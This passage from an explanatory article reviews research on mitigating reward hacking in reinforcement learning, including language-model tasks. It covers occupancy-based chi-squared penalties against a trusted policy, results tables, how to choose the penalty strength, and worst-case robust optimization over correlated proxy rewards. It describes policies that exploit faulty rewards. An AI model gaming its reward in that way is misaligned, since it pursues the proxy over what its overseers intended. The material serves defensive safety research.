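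They prefer occupancies because a small change in action probabilities can add up over a long run, as it did for the insulin policy. Suppose an agent in a good state has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a bad state that it can never leave, and γ is 0.99. If a new policy raises that chance to 2%, the action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but the discounted time in the good state falls by a third. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true return.

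They also prefer χ² to the more common KL divergence because χ² penalizes unfamiliar behaviour more heavily. If the new policy makes a move 100 times as often as the trusted one, the ratio counts as 100 in χ² but as its logarithm, about 4.6, in KL.

The table shows the median true return over five training runs in four settings, with the best penalty of each kind. Traffic and insulin returns are in thousands.

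| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not tested |

Occupancy penalties worked clearly better than action penalties for insulin and slightly better for traffic. In the epidemic task, the best occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the trusted policy and the one trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response, so the researchers compared χ² with KL instead. The return was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers expect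 occupancy and action penalties to differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to choose the best strength for each penalty, which nobody can do when the true reward is unknown. Their theory suggests λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the training reward's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the trusted policy. In the corridor, this formula fails if the trusted policy always takes the detour. Along the detour r is 1, so λ is 0 and the agent is free to take the direct route. Any λ above zero would rule out the direct route, because the trusted policy's occupancy there is zero and dividing by it makes χ² infinite. It would also rule out a safe short cut that the trusted policy had never taken.

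There may be no suitable strength at all. Suppose the trusted policy takes the detour with two wasted moves, for a reduced return of 88. The ordinary detour returns 90 and the direct route 92. If D is each route's distance from the trusted policy, the penalty favours the ordinary detour only when

λ × D_detour < 2 and λ × (D_direct − D_detour) > 2

Both can hold only if the direct route is more than twice as far from the trusted policy as the ordinary detour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies this kind of test to four gridworlds, with ten training seeds each. In many cases, no value of λ ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and the policy that exploited the faulty reward.

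### Prepare for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the method by considering every reward that has a given correlation r with the training reward under the trusted policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these. With the rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, the agent maximizes

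r × J_reduced(π) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − J_reduced(π)²)

In tests that included the same four settings, this gave better worst-case returns than the original method, while the true returns remained competitive. Part of the improvement came from training the classifier more thoroughly, since the original method also did better with a well-trained classifier. The worst-case scores leave out trajectories that visit states and actions the trusted policy never reaches. The frequency of those trajectories is reported separately. If the trusted policy always takes the detour, this would exclude every run along the direct route from the worst-case scores.

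Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes a known list of features and searches for the worst weights. Those weights show which features leave the policy most exposed, so a designer knows which part of the reward to reconsider. When the researchers scored the policies with features absent from training, the general version lost little, but the version with the feature list lost some of its advantage.
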